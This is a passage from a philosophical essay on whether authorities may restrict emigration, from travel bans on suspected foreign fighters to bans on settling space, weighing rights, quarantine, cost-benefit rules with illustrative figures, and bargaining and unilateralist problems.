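Forecasters could avoid some of this confusion by giving two probabilities, one for the harm if the person leaves and one for the harm if the authority stops them. The difference is how much the restriction would reduce the risk. For foreign fighters, Hegghammer's one in nine is an estimate of the probability if they leave, but the probability if they are stopped is much less certain.

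## What may be done to people who have done no wrong

Suppose again that officials hold back 500 harmless people to stop nine dangerous ones. Better forecasting would reduce the number of harmless people held back, but it would not settle whether officials may hold back any of them. That depends partly on what those people lose, and therefore on why being able to leave matters.

### Why leaving matters

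The philosopher Daniel Sharp (2023, *The Right to Emigrate*) thinks no single reason is enough to justify a right to emigrate. He begins with protection, because people whose government persecutes them or cannot feed them need to be able to seek safety elsewhere. But protection doesn't explain why it would be wrong for Norway to stop its citizens from leaving, since they have little to flee from.

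Freedom explains more of the right to emigrate. Oberman points out that people can't freely marry, worship, work or meet others if they can't reach the places where they want to do so, so a right to move supports those freedoms. Sharp agrees but thinks this leaves something out. He imagines that Canada justly annexes the United States and then forbids emigration. Canadians could now move around a far larger territory, yet in one respect the ban seems just as bad as it would have been within Canada's old borders.

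He explains this by appealing to equality. Even in a good democracy, officials have much more power than the people they govern, and few people can easily avoid it. Emigration frees a person from that power. The option to leave also helps people who stay, much as a right to divorce can improve a marriage that lasts, because a government whose citizens can leave has a reason to listen to them.

The philosopher Michael Blake considers the right to leave as important as freedom of conscience. Blake (2016) argues in *Ethics, Politics, and Emigration* that a state must be able to justify its use of force to the person it coerces, as someone with a life of their own. Telling them that they have a moral duty to others is not enough, because people disagree about their duties, and many duties, such as giving to charity, may not be for the law to enforce. Blake accepts that an extreme emergency could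 override the right to leave.

Oberman thinks emergencies can override the right to emigrate more easily. A government may sometimes ban a march that would start a riot, and he sees no reason to treat emigration differently. He distinguishes curtailing a right, which can be justified, from violating it, which by definition cannot. A short restriction is therefore easier to defend than a long one. Blake objects that jailing someone wrongly for a day is still unjust, but his example assumes the jailing was wrong, which is the point in dispute.

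They disagree less about predicted violence than about doctors who emigrate. Blake says that laws against assault can be justified to everyone, including the people they punish, because everyone has a body that needs protection. A rule against leaving in order to kill people might be justified in the same way, since anyone could be a victim, but anyone could also be one of the 500 harmless people. Someone choosing the rule without knowing which they would be might accept a ban that rarely caught the wrong person, but reject one that was wrong 98 per cent of the time.

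### Founding a new society

Philosophers who defend the right to leave usually have in mind someone moving to an existing country. The Boers who left the Cape wanted to found new societies, as would-be settlers on Mars do, and the usual arguments vary more in how well they support people with that aim.

Founders have a strong claim based on the need for protection if they face persecution and no safe country will admit them. That claim is weak if they could move to a safe country. Mars is also an unlikely refuge because a broken air supply could kill everyone there.

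The argument from freedom depends on how much the settlement already means to the people who want to found it. Oberman distinguishes *attachments*, such as a spouse or a religion someone has already chosen, from *possibilities* they might choose later, and thinks attachments usually matter more. For most people, life on Mars is one possibility among many. Some philosophers hold that people are entitled only to an adequate range of options, which Earth seems to provide. But for a religious community that has spent twenty years preparing to move together, the settlement is already an attachment.

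Blake also values the relationships people build with others who consent to them, which supports a group of willing founders. But everyone the settlement affects has to consent. The Boers had each other's consent but not that of the Africans whose land they took. This objection would not apply on an empty planet.

Equality seems to support founders most, since they might escape the power of every existing state. Sharp accepts that equality gives some reason to want such an exit to exist, but he doubts that this reason is decisive, because people probably have a duty to take part in some form of social cooperation. Founders could reply that they will cooperate with each other. Their children, however, would be born under a government they had not chosen and would need a spacecraft to get away from it, so they could have less chance of escape than the founders had.

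### Confining someone for what they may choose

Some writers would rule out most preventive restrictions on innocent people, however strong the forecast. Morse (1999), in *Neither Desert nor Disease*, argues that a free society has no moral or political warrant to confine, or "similarly oppress", responsible people who have done no wrong. The law normally confines dangerous people because they have committed a crime or because they are not responsible for the danger they pose, usually due to mental illness. Neither ground applies to a sane adult who has committed no crime. Morse (2011), in *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, accepts that keeping to these two grounds will make the public somewhat less safe.

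His best argument is that a responsible person can still decide not to commit the crime. To lock him up because of a forecast is to treat his decision as already made. The criminologist Andrew von Hirsch compared people treated in this way to circus animals, which have to be restrained because they cannot understand that harming others is wrong. (The objection protects responsible agents, so it would cover an AI system only if the system were one.)

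Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, doubts that preventive detention is always disrespectful. Road builders put up barriers between lanes without waiting to see which drivers will be careful, and nobody feels insulted. A tax office that checks the very rich more closely because they cheat more often is acting on a prediction of moral failure, and that does not seem disrespectful either. Douglas suggests that a prediction may be unfair when it relies on facts the person isn't responsible for, such as age or sex, but not when it relies on past conduct or declared plans.

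This seems a better test than a general ban on predictions. A football supporter's record of fighting would pass it. The Soviet Union's refusals to let people leave because of a relative's job would fail. But Douglas's examples are mild, as he recognises. A driver loses nothing from a barrier, while a would-be emigrant may lose the life they had planned, and a fair prediction is only part of what would justify that loss.

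Morse's position is also harder to maintain when people are leaving for good. One reason to leave a dangerous but innocent adult free is that police can act if he commits a crime and the threat of punishment may deter him. Magistrates at the Cape could neither act against most emigrants nor deter them, and nobody from Earth could do either around another star. The loss of public safety that Morse accepts could then be much greater.

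American law has not followed his principle consistently. Morse (2004), in *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders*, found that purely preventive detention was more common than people usually assume, and predicted that it would continue. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed judges to refuse bail to people accused of serious crimes because they were dangerous, even if they posed no flight risk. It called this detention regulation rather than punishment. Corrado (1996), in *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey*, considers the objection that a new label cannot make it acceptable to imprison the innocent. He doubts that this objection is decisive, because the law already restricts people's freedom in many ways for reasons other than punishment.

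Five years later the Court took a stricter view. Louisiana had kept Terry Foucha in a mental hospital after a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity. Doctors agreed he had recovered, but state law required him to prove he was no longer dangerous. The Court struck down that law in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), reasoning that the state could not punish someone it had not convicted. Corrado complains that the Court did not explain clearly why Foucha's detention counted as punishment when detention before trial did not.

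### What past conduct changes

Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, argues that people normally benefit from a presumption that they will obey the law, but can forfeit it by committing a serious crime. Losing the presumption would be part of the punishment, so the loss would have to be proportionate to the crime. This argument could justify barring a convicted hooligan from a tournament, but not restricting someone with a clean record.

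Ferzan's *Beyond Crime and Commitment* would allow the state to act before a conviction. In self-defence, a culpable attacker's own conduct gives the defender a right to respond. Ferzan argues that a person who begins a course of criminal conduct similarly gives the state a right to stop them. A man who packs his bags and buys a ticket to join the Islamic State has gone beyond daydreaming and begun such a course. Taking his passport would fit her theory well, because it would stop him without punishing him for killings he has not committed.

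It is hard to decide when a course of conduct begins. If buying a ticket counts, a government may also want to count asking about the fare, and then reading the group's magazine. Ferzan's theory protects innocent people only if the first step is definite enough that they can avoid taking it by accident.

Howard, in *Recidivism and Risk*, rejects the common view that the state may take away someone's liberty only to stop an imminent threat. He thinks the state may sometimes do so even before the person has formed an intention to do harm. He seems right that imminence is too strict a condition. Imminence matters mainly because a distant threat can usually be dealt with later by milder means. That may not be true of a ship bound for another star, which might be centuries from hurting anyone when it launches but could be impossible to stop afterwards.

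But Howard's argument applies only to offenders whose crimes suggest that they will reoffend. He thinks they have a duty to reduce the risk they pose, for instance through rehabilitation, and that the state may enforce it. If an offender does everything asked of him and remains gravely dangerous, Howard would still let the state restrict him, though it would then wrong him to some extent and owe him compensation. A settler with no record has committed no crime that could give rise to a duty to reduce risk.

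### The quarantine analogy

Corrado lists taxes, military service and zoning laws as restrictions that are not punishments, but quarantine is the closest comparison to a travel ban. A traveller who may have caught a dangerous disease has done nothing wrong, yet most people think a government may isolate him for a time. If danger is enough to justify quarantine, it might also be enough to justify stopping a traveller whom officials expect to join a massacre.

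Morse accepts quarantine but denies that it sets a precedent for detaining people because of what they are predicted to do. He says it is aimed at microorganisms and can be justified without predicting that anyone will act. Douglas wonders why the source of a risk should matter so much, since diseases and bombs can both kill people. He also points out that quarantine sometimes covers people in an affected area who probably aren't infected, so confining any one of them may do little good. Detaining an unrepentant terrorist who has already served his sentence could prevent much more harm.

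The analogy with quarantine has two weaknesses that do not depend on blame. An infected person can't be persuaded not to infect others by breathing, but a warning or a threat of punishment may deter a would-be attacker, so it is harder to show that confining him is necessary. Quarantine also usually has a natural end. If a disease shows itself within two weeks, waiting that long will reveal whether a traveller has caught it. Waiting two weeks to see whether a man attacks anyone would reveal very little about what he would do in Syria, and nothing about what his grandchildren would do on Mars.

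Quarantine is therefore a better precedent for brief restrictions than for long ones. Miller (2021), in *Preventive Detention of Terrorists*, would allow short detention of people who are highly likely to incite a mob, during a lawfully declared emergency such as the communal violence in the Indian states of Bihar and Gujarat. He says that trading off the rights of suspects is different from detaining innocent people indefinitely to protect other innocent people, and he does not propose the latter.

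Miller also compares members of groups like the Islamic State to enemy soldiers, whom a state may hold until the fighting ends. Soldiers have what he calls a *standing intention* to kill, even when they are not fighting. A recruit on his way to join such a group comes close to having this intention, but a family moving to Mars does not.

People who accept restrictions on the quarantine model often add that the state should compensate those it restricts. Yuksekdag (2018), in *How to Understand Limitations of the Right to Exit*, explains why by distinguishing a right's *scope* from its *weight*. The scope of free speech does not include entering a stranger's house to make a speech, so a speaker who is kept out loses nothing he was entitled to. Weight matters when a person does have the right but something more important outweighs it, as may happen in an emergency. Overriding the right still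 wrongs him, even if it is justified, and he should receive compensation.

In cases of predicted harm, this distinction separates the nine dangerous people from the 500 harmless ones. A right to leave presumably does not include leaving in order to enslave someone, so anyone who would have done so has no grounds to complain about being stopped. The others were entitled to go, and the state owes them something for stopping them. Because officials cannot tell the two groups apart, they would have to compensate everyone or no one.

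Oberman disagrees that the state must always pay, because a poor country fighting an epidemic may have more urgent uses for the money than compensating people in quarantine. That is a fair reason to excuse a poor country, but it would not excuse rich governments that kept a few thousand would-be settlers on Earth.

### If the crime were certain

Much of the objection to preventive restriction is that the prediction might be wrong, but philosophers have also debated whether prevention would be justified without that risk. In 1992 Christopher New imagined a motorist who was sure to speed the next day and whom the police could not catch afterwards. If the police knew this beyond reasonable doubt, New saw no good reason why they should not fine him in advance. Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that the motorist was still innocent and could change his mind, and that respect for him required leaving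 him free to do so, however sure everyone was that he would speed.

Smilansky seems right about punishment, but preventing a crime is different from punishing one. New's motorist does speed in the end, so his fine at least corresponds to an offence. If a travel ban works, the offence never happens and the traveller is never guilty of it, so the ban cannot be a deserved punishment, however certain the prediction.

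Predicted harm could justify the ban as defence of someone else. Suppose officials knew that a man would kill a stranger if he boarded a plane, and that nothing milder than keeping him off it would save the stranger. If they left him free to change his mind, the stranger would die, and the man had no right to kill in any case. Officials could keep him off the plane, but they should not fine him or give him a criminal record.

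Real officials never have this kind of certainty about an individual, although they may come closer to it about a group. Suppose 1,000 ships are ready to leave for other stars, and everyone knows that exactly one crew will found a settlement that destroys an inhabited planet, but nobody knows which crew. Each crew is 99.9 per cent likely to be harmless. If billions of people live on the planet, it seems right to keep every ship at home. The size of the disaster would justify this, as with quarantine, and the 999 harmless crews would still have a claim to compensation.

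### Parents and descendants

In the fleet example, as in much of the argument about space, an authority would stop one group of people to prevent harm by another. Deudney and Torres mostly fear the settlers' descendants. The settlers have begun no crime, so neither Walen's theory nor Ferzan's applies to them. They cannot disprove a forecast about the year 2400 by behaving well, or make a binding promise for people not yet born.

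Like travellers in quarantine, who may pass on a disease while wishing nobody any harm, the settlers may found a dangerous society with the best intentions. But the settlers' great-grandchildren will be able to choose what they do, which a microbe cannot. Governments of the time could also bargain with them or deter them.

One argument for restricting emigrants whose descendants are predicted to do harm is that the emigrants would knowingly create the danger. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a nursery shares the blame if a child fires it. The comparison is weaker when an adult does the harm several generations later. Each generation can choose to disarm or make peace, and people do not normally hold a man responsible for a murder committed by his great-great-grandson.

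Another argument is that a ban on settling Mars would take nothing from the settlers' descendants, because without a settlement they would never exist. The ban would burden only the would-be parents, who could still live on Earth.

This argument is also a problem for the ban's defenders. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large decisions affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born. He called the resulting puzzle the *non-identity problem*. After a few centuries, a decision to settle Mars would probably have changed who was living on Earth as well. Someone killed by a Martian weapon in 2400 could condemn the attackers, but she could not say that an earlier ban on settlement would have saved her, because under the ban she would probably never have been born.

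The ban's defenders can answer that a future in which millions die violently is worse than one without such deaths, even if different people live in each, and most people would probably agree. But if the quality of the future matters regardless of who lives in it, the good lives that Martians might have had seem to matter too. Some philosophers deny this because they think there is strong reason to prevent terrible lives but little or none to create happy ones. Anyone who wants to ban settlement for the sake of people centuries from now needs either to defend that view or to count the good lives the ban would prevent as a reason against it.

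The reasoning is also hard to limit to space. Suppose that one person in 1,000 kills someone during their life, and that everyone has two children. Ignoring marriages between relatives, a person alive today would have 4,094 descendants after eleven generations, or roughly three centuries. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them kills someone is

1 − 0.999^4094 ≈ 0.98

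Nearly every parent will probably have a killer among their descendants, but almost nobody thinks this justifies stopping people from having children. Mars is different because a single hostile settlement might kill millions, and no police force could reach it in time. The danger comes from weapons and the lack of government, so an authority that could control the weapons or govern the settlements would have much less reason to restrict emigration.

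The case for restricting parents is strongest when nobody will be able to act later, as with a settlement around another star. Even then, the mere possibility that their remote descendants will be violent is not enough to justify a restriction, because anyone's remote descendants might be violent.

### The restrictor's own power

A body that could stop every departure would also be dangerous. If it could use that power as it liked, it would dominate everyone who might want to leave. It could also use the power for purposes other than safety, as the Soviet Union and China seem to have done with their exit bans.

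Sharp, following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, says that unequal power is less objectionable if it is limited in time or scope, if somebody higher up can control it, or if people can easily avoid it. A worldwide ban on settling space would work only if it was inescapable, since settlers would otherwise launch from whichever country allowed it, but that would also make its power so worrying. If the body enforcing the ban controlled only launches, people could at least still move between countries.

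Independent review would provide some check on the authority that imposes a restriction. A court would need to see the evidence and be able to lift the restriction. The authority should have to prove the danger, unlike in Louisiana, where Foucha had to prove that he was safe. Review works best for a named person with a record. There would be no such evidence about would-be settlers on Mars, so a court would have to examine the forecast itself and ask whether a milder policy had become possible since the ban began.

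The review would also have to come before people were due to leave. In *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling*, Beyleveld and Brownsword discuss *technological management*, which makes a forbidden act impossible instead of punishing it. Their examples include supermarket trolleys that lock when someone tries to take them off the premises. A rocket that could not start without an official code would work in the same way. People can challenge an ordinary law at their trial after breaking it, but this kind of lock would stop them from breaking the rule in the first place, so they would need a way to challenge it beforehand. Beyleveld and Brownsword would allow such measures only if they were compatible with the community's moral principles.

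Time limits help only if renewal is difficult. Miller warns that a government can turn a short detention into an indefinite one by repeatedly renewing the order. France's two-year maximum on exit bans is one protection against this, and requiring new evidence for each renewal would be another. A ban meant to last for centuries, like Deudney's, could at least expire every twenty years or so unless legislatures voted to renew it. This would give a say to people who had none in the original decision, though many would-be settlers would be too old to go by the time the ban ended.

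Compensation would make the authority take account of the harmless people it holds back, who otherwise cost it nothing, though it would not give anyone back the life they had planned. Suppose the authority paid £10,000 to each of the 509 people it held back in the earlier example. The total would be £5.09 million, or about £566,000 for each of the nine dangerous people it stopped. Those nine would be paid too, since nobody would know who they were.

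## Choosing between a ban, a delay, conditions and free departure

Paying £10,000 to everyone held back puts a price on one cost of a restriction. An authority could go further and weigh all the costs against the harm it expects to prevent. A simple rule would be to restrict people only if

p × r × H > C + B + D

Here p is the chance that the leavers would do the harm if left free, H is the size of the harm, and r is the share of that harm the measure would prevent. The terms that count against the measure are C, the burden on the people restricted; B, the good their leaving would have done; and D, the harm the measure would shift to another place or victim.

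### A travel ban in numbers

Suppose officials are considering a two-year travel ban on a man who may want to join an armed group abroad. All the figures are invented, and the unit is a year of someone's life. There is a 1 in 50 chance that he would kill two people, each with 40 years left to live, so H is 80 and p × H is 1.6. The ban would prevent only half of this harm, because he might evade it and the group might recruit someone else. The left side of the rule is therefore 0.8.

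Suppose the ban is as bad for him as losing five weeks of life, or about 0.1 of a year, and that his travels might otherwise have done good worth another 0.1. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance he would kill one person at home out of frustration, so D is 0.4. The right side adds up to 0.6, and the ban passes.

| Assumption | p × r × H | C + B + D | Does the ban pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
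| Original figures | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| The burden on him is twice as heavy | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes |
| The ban prevents 30 per cent of the harm, not 50 | 0.48 | 0.6 | No |
| The chance of a killing at home is 2 per cent, not 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |

Small changes in r or D reverse the answer. A lower p would too, but police can at least look for evidence of what a man intends to do. They have much less evidence about whether the group would replace him, or how he would react to losing his passport.

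A ban can pass the rule and still be worse than a milder measure. Suppose officials could instead require the leaver to apply for permission before each trip, and that this would prevent only 40 per cent of the harm but have downsides totalling 0.2. Its net benefit would be 0.44, compared with 0.2 for the ban, so it would be the better choice even though it would prevent less of the harm.

### A ban on settling space in numbers

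Now suppose there is a one in a million chance that settlers in space will eventually destroy humanity, and that this would prevent 10 quadrillion (10^16) future lives. A ban has a one in ten chance of holding long enough to stop them. The unit this time is a whole life, and the left side of the rule is

0.000001 × 0.1 × 10^16 = 1 billion

Suppose a ban does very great harm, equal to 100 million lives. If the chance of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent is one in a million, the ban's expected benefit still far exceeds that harm. If the chance is really one in 100 million, the expected benefit falls to 10 million lives, a tenth of the harm. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two probabilities.

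The size of H is just as uncertain. If we count only the 10 billion or so people on Earth at the time, the left side is 1,000 lives. Someone could therefore get almost any answer by choosing how much weight to give people who may never exist.

The benefits of leaving can be just as large, since a settlement might save humanity by surviving a disaster on Earth. If the chance of that is also one in a million, and the ban again has a one in ten chance of preventing that rescue, B rises by 1 billion lives. The total loss from the ban is then 1.1 billion lives, and the ban fails the test. Nobody can measure either of these two tiny probabilities, yet the decision depends on which is larger.

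### Tiny chances of vast harm

One objection is that a rule like this could justify almost any restriction. For example, someone could propose banning radio broadcasts in case hostile aliens hear them. However unlikely such aliens are, a large enough H would outweigh the loss of radio.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why this is hard to avoid. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. He then offers a hundred years, with the chance reduced by another 0.1 per cent, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

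A theory that stops somewhere along the way requires turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call such a theory *timid*. They call a theory that goes all the way *reckless*, because it requires giving up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

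The same problem arises with harm. A reckless authority would impose any burden, however heavy and certain, to avoid even a tiny chance of a large enough disaster.

One reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that the result then depends on how someone describes the possibilities. With Stone's star systems, for example, a government that ignored any chance below one in a million would ignore the risk from each system, even though a disaster somewhere was almost certain. Barrington adds that someone who ignores small chances is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

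Another reply is that value has a limit, so that beyond some point extra lives hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible for bad outcomes, since another year of suffering does not seem to matter any less when others have already suffered. And if the limit applies to total value, past lives included, the importance of saving people today could depend on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt.

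*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) concludes that it is more reasonable to accept fanaticism's strange verdicts than to reject them. Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against them, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. For instance, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million.

Even if Wilkinson is right, his conclusion does not support a ban on settling space. He argues that a tiny chance of something enormous can outweigh a modest certainty, but a ban and a settlement both carry such chances. The law professor Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious dangers before they have proof. If every possible danger calls for action, and the action is dangerous too, the principle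 forbids every option. Defenders answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, that only serious dangers count and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. That is a good answer for asbestos but a poor one for Mars, because nobody knows whether settling it or banning settlement is riskier.

Torres recommends choosing the space policy with the least bad worst outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use this rule only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, the threats are realistic, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious policy guarantees. Space settlement seems to fail the last condition, since many of its supporters care a great deal about the lives it would make possible. Staying on Earth does not guarantee an acceptable minimum either, because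 humanity could die out without leaving.

### Rights that count for more than costs

The rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that this kind of sum neglects autonomy and whether people chose a risk or had it imposed on them. Taking away a man's passport restricts him for other people's safety, while letting him travel endangers villagers he might kill for the sake of his freedom.

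One way to give rights more weight is to multiply the burden on an innocent person:

p × r × H > k × C + B + D

If k is 10, the right side in the travel example rises from 0.6 to 1.5, and the ban fails. It passes only if k is below 3. The value of k might be 1 for someone who has already begun a criminal plan, which would fit the view that his conduct has weakened his claim to be left alone.

Multiplying the burden on would-be settlers makes little difference in the space example. If they bear 10 million of the 100 million lives' worth of losses, a k of 10 raises the total to 190 million, still far below 1 billion. Someone who thinks rights should protect people from very speculative forecasts therefore needs a firmer limit. They could ignore harms below a certain probability, although Barrington's objection would apply to that too. Or they could forbid restrictions on innocent people except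 in an emergency.

The people leavers might harm also have rights. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that governments must reject a policy that might plausibly violate people's basic rights if another policy would not, however unlikely the violation is. He was writing about climate change, where he thinks rich countries could cut emissions without violating anyone's rights. An exit ban is harder to defend this way, because it limits a basic right. His argument is much stronger for a milder condition, such as a rule that settlers may not build weapons that could reach Earth.

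### The value of waiting

People may learn something during a delay, an advantage that the rule leaves out. Economists call the value of this learning *quasi-option value*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, credits the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Delay has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and there is a chance to find out more before deciding.

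Suppose a ship is ready to leave for another star. There is a 90 per cent chance that the settlement would be harmless and bring a benefit of 100, and a 10 per cent chance that it would cause a loss of 500. A launch today is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

That is better than a permanent ban, which is worth 0. But suppose fifty years of research would reveal whether the settlement was dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 80. The authority would then launch only if the settlement was safe, so waiting is worth

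0.9 × 80 = 72

The quasi-option value is the gain over the best choice available today, which is 72 − 40 = 32.

If the research would reveal nothing, waiting and then launching would be worth only 22, so it would be better to launch now. If the research never raised a false alarm, waiting would be the better choice as long as the research had more than a 36 per cent chance of finding a real danger.

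A delay is easiest to justify when someone can say what they expect to learn during it. Physicists may find out whether anyone could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. Police who seize a passport for 14 days may find messages on the traveller's phone. But fifty more years on Earth would reveal little about how an independent society on Mars would behave. A small base that still depended on supplies from Earth would probably reveal more.

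Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes delay as a sacrifice made to keep options open while new information arrives. That sacrifice is wasted if the delay itself becomes irreversible. A ban meant to last fifty years could create an agency whose staff and budget depend on keeping it, and by the time it was due to end, the engineers who knew how to build the ships would have retired. A monitor like Forethought's nightwatchman could be even harder to undo, because every probe would carry any mistake in its rules.

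The OECD chapter notes a similar difficulty with climate change. Waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. An early launch into space could be irreversible, but delay also risks an irreversible loss, because a disaster could kill everyone on Earth before anyone had left.

The value of waiting can also be small. The chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty about their future value justified keeping more of them standing, but this made much less difference than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

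### Promises that a rising power cannot keep

The calculations so far leave out the leavers' reactions to the authority's plans. In practice, each side will try to anticipate the other. If the settlers would rather live in peace and Earth would rather let them go, they could agree that Earth will permit the settlement and the settlers will never threaten Earth. But the settlers may become strong enough to ignore the agreement, and both sides know this when they make it.

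The political scientist Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this a *commitment problem*. He argues that it can cause a war even when each side knows exactly what the other wants and neither is especially greedy. The declining side may attack early because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

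Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when such a war would happen. Let Δ be the increase in the rising side's chance of winning a war, and d the share of what they are fighting over that a war would destroy. If the shift happens in one step and both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight now when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, Earth would attack only if Δ were more than 0.25. It would attack a settlement whose chance of winning was about to rise from 10 to 40 per cent, but not if the chance was about to rise only to 30 per cent. If a war would destroy more than half of everything at stake, Earth would not attack, because Δ would have to be more than 1, which is impossible.

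This is only partly reassuring. The formula is based on the assumption that a war destroys the same share whenever it happens, but an attack on a young settlement might do Earth very little damage, while a later war could ruin the planet. Earth would then have a strong reason to attack early. Powell finds that agreements fail because of large, rapid shifts in power, so a settlement that grew over three centuries would be less likely to provoke an attack than an AI system that became much more capable in a month. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to countries trying to build superintelligent AI and argues that there is a significant risk that one will attack before a rival succeeds.

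A ban on leaving is milder than an attack, but both are ways for the stronger side to act before it loses its advantage. Both also give the other side a reason to hurry. If governments announced that they would close space to settlers in 2050, anyone who wanted to go would try to leave before then, perhaps in a less safe ship. Settlers who expected governments on Earth to stop them from growing would also have a reason to arm in secret.

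Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by limiting its own strength, because this may save it from attack. Settlers could similarly agree to keep depending on Earth for a vital part, or to let inspectors live among them. These conditions would restrict the settlers but also make their promise not to do harm believable, which might be the only way to get permission to leave. Retief's manifesto, by contrast, gave the Africans whom the Boers would meet no way to enforce its promises.

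### When one party can decide for everyone

Bargaining is harder still when many parties can act alone. Suppose several companies can each launch a settlement and all want what is best for humanity, but a launch would do harm. Each company estimates the value of a launch for itself, and some estimates will be too high. A launch will happen if even one company wrongly decides that it is a good idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

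If each of N companies has a chance e of wrongly judging the launch to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − e)^N

If e is 16 per cent, five companies would produce a harmful launch 58 per cent of the time, and twenty would do so 97 per cent of the time, even if none of them were selfish or careless.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many others could have released rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

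The curse also affects people who want to restrict others. If twenty governments each have a veto over a launch that would do good, and each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one will block it 97 per cent of the time. The most pessimistic government decides for everyone, just as one permanent member can block a resolution in the United Nations Security Council. The same is true if any one of several countries could shoot down a ship on its own. A government that is more frightened than all the others should therefore ask whether it has noticed something they missed or has made the largest error.

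A majority vote reduces both problems. With five independent voters and the same error rate, the majority would be wrong about 3 per cent of the time. But voters who read the same reports or fear the same rival will make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be higher.

Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to act may leave out people who never developed the means because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among countries with large rockets would have this bias, and would also exclude most of the people a hostile settlement could harm.

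The strongest objection is that mavericks who ignored general disapproval have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. They admit that following the majority might not have made the past better, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too hostile to independent action for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, makes their admission central to its criticism of their argument. The historical record is a good reason to protect dissent, but a weaker reason to let one company make an irreversible decision that could endanger everyone.

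### Six ways to respond

An authority can combine measures, for example by delaying a launch until a monitor is ready. Free departure has a continuing cost if third parties need defences against the leavers. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat, so defences have to be affordable as well as effective.

| Instrument | Where someone tried or proposed it | What it needs to work | How it fails |
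|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Britain's line of 1763, French exit bans, Deudney's plan for Mars | Control over every way out, and good evidence of danger | People evade it or do harm at home, and a complete ban hides its own mistakes |
| Delay | Spain's pause in 1550, British passport seizures at ports | Something to learn during the wait, and a firm end date | It ends with nothing settled, or officials keep renewing it |
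| Law that follows the leavers | Britain's Punishment Act of 1836 | Courts and police close to where the leavers settle | Nobody enforces it, or the leavers move beyond its reach |
| Built-in monitor | Forethought's nightwatchman | Provable limits on its power, and a place on board from the first dangerous launch | A shared fault spreads everywhere, or nobody can correct its rules |
| Payment to stay | Western grants to former Soviet weapons scientists | Steady funding, and leavers who mainly want work or money | It pays people who would have stayed anyway, and they can still pass on knowledge from home |
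| Free departure with defences | Hegghammer's advice to watch returning fighters, Ćirković's case for settling space | Third parties who can defend themselves at a cost they can bear | It leaves victims without defences exposed, and no defence stops a disaster like vacuum decay |
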